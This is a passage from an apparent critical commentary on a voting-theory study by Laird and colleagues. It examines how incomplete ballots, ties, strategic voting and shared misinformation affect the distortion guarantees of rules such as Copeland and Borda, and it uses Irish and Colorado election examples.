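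The effect of candidates' popularity is less clear. Laird and colleagues write that a high value of their concentration parameter produces one strong candidate and a low value even support, but their formula does the opposite. Their tests with "strong" candidates may therefore have used evenly matched candidates. The final simulation isn't affected, because it uses a value at which every division of support is equally likely.

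It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the voting rule. An earlier study of randomly drawn single-member districts with plurality voting found an average of 38.39 Democratic seats, close to the simulation's 38.2. That study used different election data, so Laird and colleagues draw no strong conclusion, but the existing map may explain part of the gap between 46 and 38.2.

### What the model leaves out

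Most voters don't rank every candidate. In Dublin West, the median ballot listed three of the nine candidates, and Laird and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of ballots in Cambridge council elections from 2007 to 2017 were complete. Short ballots don't affect Plurality or Random Dictator, but Plurality Veto needs a new rule for voters who haven't ranked any of the remaining candidates.

Copeland's distortion guarantee fails when ballots are incomplete. If every voter lists only one name, each pairwise contest compares first places, so Copeland elects the Plurality winner. The guarantee can also fail with longer ballots. Suppose eight good candidates share one position and a ninth, W, is elsewhere. Voters at the shared position list three of the eight at random, so each good candidate appears on only three eighths of these ballots. W then beats all eight head to head if just over 27% of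 voters support it, and its total distance is 2.7 times the minimum. This happens at every θ, whereas with complete ballots Copeland's distortion at θ = 2 is at most 2.

Ballot length can also depend on preferences. Gormley and Murphy infer that Dublin West voters tended to rank the Sinn Féin candidate first or not at all. The Colorado simulation cuts ballots at random, so it doesn't capture this dependence.

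**Ties.** *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes an R package that extends Plackett–Luce to allow ties and incomplete rankings. Ties barely weaken the results for majority contests. If a tie counts as half a vote for each candidate, it has the same expected effect as a coin flip, and nearly indifferent voters in the model already choose almost at random. When θ is high, ties could lower the distortion, because voters with very weak preferences would no longer create a slim majority for the worse candidate.

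**Strategic voting.** With two candidates, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less, so the results for majority rule still hold. The results for Random Dictator also hold, because a voter whose ballot is drawn gets whoever is first on it. Strategy can help under Plurality, because supporters of similar candidates can agree on one instead of splitting their votes.

Strategic voting can break the guarantees of Copeland and Borda. Suppose three equally large camps all rank a hopeless fourth candidate second to hurt each other's favourites. Their ballots then match those of the three camps in the utility model without noise, and both rules again elect the fourth candidate, who can be arbitrarily far from all the voters.

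**Shared errors.** The model assumes that voters make mistakes independently, as does the utility model of Alipour and Goyal, so the mistakes average out in a large election. But a misleading news story can push many voters in the same direction, and adding more voters doesn't cancel that. During the 1997 presidential campaign, former co-workers publicly criticised Adi Roche, an early favourite, and her fitted strength fell from 0.35 to 0.26 in nine days. Some of this shift may have been a reasonable response to new information, but voters clearly did not shift independently.

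Suppose θ = 2 and a false story multiplies every voter's odds in favour of W over B by k. Repeating the calculation for two candidates, with voters at B and between B and W, gives a cost ratio of

√(1 + k)

Without the story, k is 1 and the ratio is √2. If k is 4, W can win when 69% of the voters are 0.447 of the way from B to W and the rest are at B, and the ratio is 2.24. Other voter positions might give a higher ratio. The ratio grows with k, so the guarantee for large elections holds only if there is a limit on how far a shared error can move the odds.
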